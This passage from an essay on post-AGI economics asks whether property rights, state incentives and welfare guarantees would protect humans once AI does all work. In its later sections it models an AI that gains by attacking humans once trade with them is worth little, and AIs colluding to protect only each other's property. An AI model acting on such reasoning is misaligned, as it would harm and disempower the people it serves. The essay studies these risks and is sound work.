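The monarchy is an even weaker precedent for losing everything. English kings never owned everything or had absolute power, and they needed Parliament's consent to raise most taxes. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in exchange for a fixed annual payment. His successors have made similar arrangements, so for more than 250 years they have received a small share of a growing economy while running less and less of it. But revolutionaries executed Louis XVI of France in 1793 and shot Nicholas II of Russia and his family in 1918.

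In each of these cases, the people who took over needed food and clean air as much as those they displaced, but machines that took over from human owners would not.

Duvenaud calls the argument that owners would lose out one of the "fuzzier parts" of his account and admits, "I don't have a slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to capture some small rent for ever. He claims only that they would be in a very vulnerable position. That is a good reason to doubt that ownership is reliable protection, which is all premise 5 requires, but a much weaker reason to expect ownership to fail.

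### Why states look after people

People who own nothing depend on the state. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who write about the economics of AI, argue that modern states look after their citizens largely because the state benefits. A government funded by taxes becomes richer and stronger when its people are healthy, educated and free to start businesses. If machines did all the work, spending on schools and clinics would no longer raise tax revenue, and a strike would no longer threaten anyone. They call this loss of motive the intelligence curse.

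The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens worse than countries with more varied economies do. A ruler who can sell oil depends less on taxpayers. Drago compares two such countries, using figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109.

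The comparison shows that a ruler can either look after or neglect people whose work he doesn't need. Eibl and Hertog think rulers provide welfare when they see it as necessary for staying in power. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s. A ruler with automated police might have less to fear from a rebellion, and so less reason to prevent one by building hospitals. Norway is a more hopeful case, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969.

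Being needed does not guarantee good treatment either. A reader of *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, an essay on how society might replace the exchange of work for security, objected that employers have enslaved and indentured workers they needed, and used violence against unions. A slave owner has reason to keep a worker alive but also to deny her freedom, so rulers' need for people is a better explanation for feeding them than for giving them rights.

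Democracies also support many people who don't produce. Rich countries spend roughly 8 per cent of their output on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work again. Pensioners get this money partly because they vote and partly because their children want them to have it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a related model that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed at a workshop Duvenaud helped to organise in July 2025. Ngo suggested that very unequal beings might live together in "healthy asymmetric" relationships, like those between parents and children. But pensioners' votes count in a society whose soldiers, police and officials are human and mostly accept election results.

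Duvenaud expects politics to become harsher if everyone lives on payments from the state. When people earn their own living, one person can gain without another losing, but if they all share a fixed budget, more for one group means less for the rest, and every group has a reason to argue that the others deserve less. He compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for the same food. People without jobs would also have time to protest all day, and he thinks governments would restrict their freedom in response. He acknowledges that people might persuade the government to enlarge the budget, which would benefit them all.

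Rulers also have a reason to protect people that doesn't depend on needing their work. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in the discussion with Critch that national leaders would die along with everyone else if the land, water and air ran out. If each government had honest AI advisers, they would warn it in time, and a few powerful countries could force companies and smaller states to stop using them up. This argument is strongest when rulers face the same danger as everyone else, as they do with an overheating planet, and it doesn't help people who are starving while their rulers have enough to eat.

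### Whether competition between states erodes welfare

Even a government that wants to look after its people may be unable to while it has dangerous rivals. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, made this argument at the July workshop, presenting joint work with Allan Dafoe. Schaeffer (2025) set out its steps in his notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that treat people badly, those institutions spread, even if the technology looked harmless.

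Suppose two rival states would each produce 100 units if they spent nothing on their people. The first spends a fifth of its output on schools and clinics, which make its workers 30 per cent more productive. It produces 130 units and has 104 left for everything else, so it is stronger than its rival, which has 100. If AI then takes over the work, the extra output disappears, and the first state has only 80 units left if it keeps spending a fifth of its output on its people, while its rival still has 100.

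Schaeffer wasn't sure whether the argument was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Its steps are simple enough to look obvious, but their importance depends on the size of the handicap, which could become very small if the economy grew much faster than the cost of keeping people alive.

In the next talk, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied to MacInnes with a model from evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies persist when successful ones spread. According to Duvenaud's *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, Patell found an equilibrium that maintains welfare if there are only two states.

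The number of competing states might affect whether they keep spending on their people. Suppose two equally strong states each spend 20 units on welfare and 80 on defence. If one moves all 100 to defence, it is stronger until the other does the same. If the other follows within a year, before either can win a war, they are equally strong again and both populations are worse off. A government that foresees this has no reason to cut welfare first. With twenty states, each government would find it harder to watch all the others, and the first to cut welfare may conquer a neighbour before the rest react. The two-state case may be realistic for a while, because the United States and China lead in AI.

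Levine and Modica reach a gloomier result in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, which models long-run conflict between societies. When outsiders have little influence, one state tends to dominate, and in their example it taxes too much, pays its officials too well and leaves its people poor. So a single winner might not restore the welfare lost to competition. Acemoglu and Robinson (2017), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, are more hopeful. In their model, the most capable states are in a continuing contest with civil society rather than dominating it. But citizens must be strong enough to keep up the contest, and Drago and Laine expect automation to take away that strength.

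*Technological Change and the International System*, a study of the past two hundred years, finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated, because their leaders feared attack or coercion. In a world of many strong states, governments would then automate faster and have less time to decide how to look after people whose work they no longer needed.

Even states at peace may spend heavily on weapons, at their people's expense. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, since a small army is then enough to deter an attack. As attacking becomes easier, their welfare falls to its lowest point in the middle of the range, then rises again when attackers have a very large advantage.

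### Guarantees and the failures they address

In his summary of the workshop, Duvenaud wrote that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". More specific proposals exist, but each addresses only some of the ways ownership could fail.

The simplest remedy for unequal holdings is to give everyone some capital. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for the government to buy each citizen a varied portfolio of shares at 18 and prevent her from selling it for some time. About 4 million Americans turn 18 every year, so a portfolio of $50,000 each would cost around $200 billion a year, or less than 1 per cent of US output. The restriction on sales stops a young owner from spending everything at once, but after it ends she may have to sell her shares to pay the rent.

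A public wealth fund could prevent that because nobody can sell her part of it. Norway's fund, which invests the state's oil income abroad, is worth about $2 trillion, or around $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend no more than about 3 per cent of it a year. But if a fund earned 10 per cent a year and spent 3 per cent, while private owners earned the same and reinvested everything, its share of total wealth would halve about every 25 years. It would need regular new money from taxes to keep up.

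A fund is also an easy target for a government that is short of money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half because of a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. This happened even though Alaskans could vote and were defending their own money.

An inalienable claim, one that its holder can't sell or lose for debt, could guarantee land or energy directly. A person entitled to the harvest of 0.2 hectares, or to 480 watts of power, wouldn't need to worry about the price of either. The guarantee would also become easier to meet as the economy grew, because the amount is fixed. The history of Native American land shows why the ban on selling matters. In 1887 Congress passed the Dawes Act, which divided tribes' common land into individual plots and let settlers buy much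 of the rest. Many owners later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

Congress had made that possible by changing the law, and a guarantee against sale protects owners only while the promise not to repeal it is kept. Reserved territory has the same weakness. A treaty of 1868 set aside the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and the United States took the hills in 1877. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Sioux were entitled to compensation, but they have refused the money because they want the land. The reservation lasted until the land became valuable to somebody stronger, and a rising opportunity cost would put any territory reserved for people in the same position. A reserve on Earth would also need the machines outside it to follow rules on pollution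 and waste heat.

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that present law makes violent conflict more likely, because an AI that can't own anything or enforce a contract has little to gain from peace. To reduce that risk, they would give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages.

Suppose people and an AI are in a simple game where each side gets 2 points if they leave each other alone. Whoever attacks first gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade gives each side another 3 points, peace is worth 5 and neither has a reason to break it. But once people have little to sell, trade with them may be worth less than 1 point to the AI, in which case the AI again does better by attacking.

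Property rights might still protect people at that stage if the AIs relied on the same legal system to protect their own property. An AI that owns a factory has a reason to support courts that punish theft, and a weaker AI might oppose robbing people because whoever robbed them could rob it next. But the AIs could agree to protect only each other's property. In the 1830s, American courts enforced settlers' titles to land while the government expelled the Cherokee from Georgia, despite an 1832 Supreme Court ruling in the tribe's favour.

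If AIs can own property, people are also more likely to lose their share by spending it, because the AIs could save nearly everything they earned. A tax on the AIs' holdings, paid into a public fund, would slow this. But the tax would have to be low enough that the AIs would rather pay it than fight, and high enough to replace what people spend.
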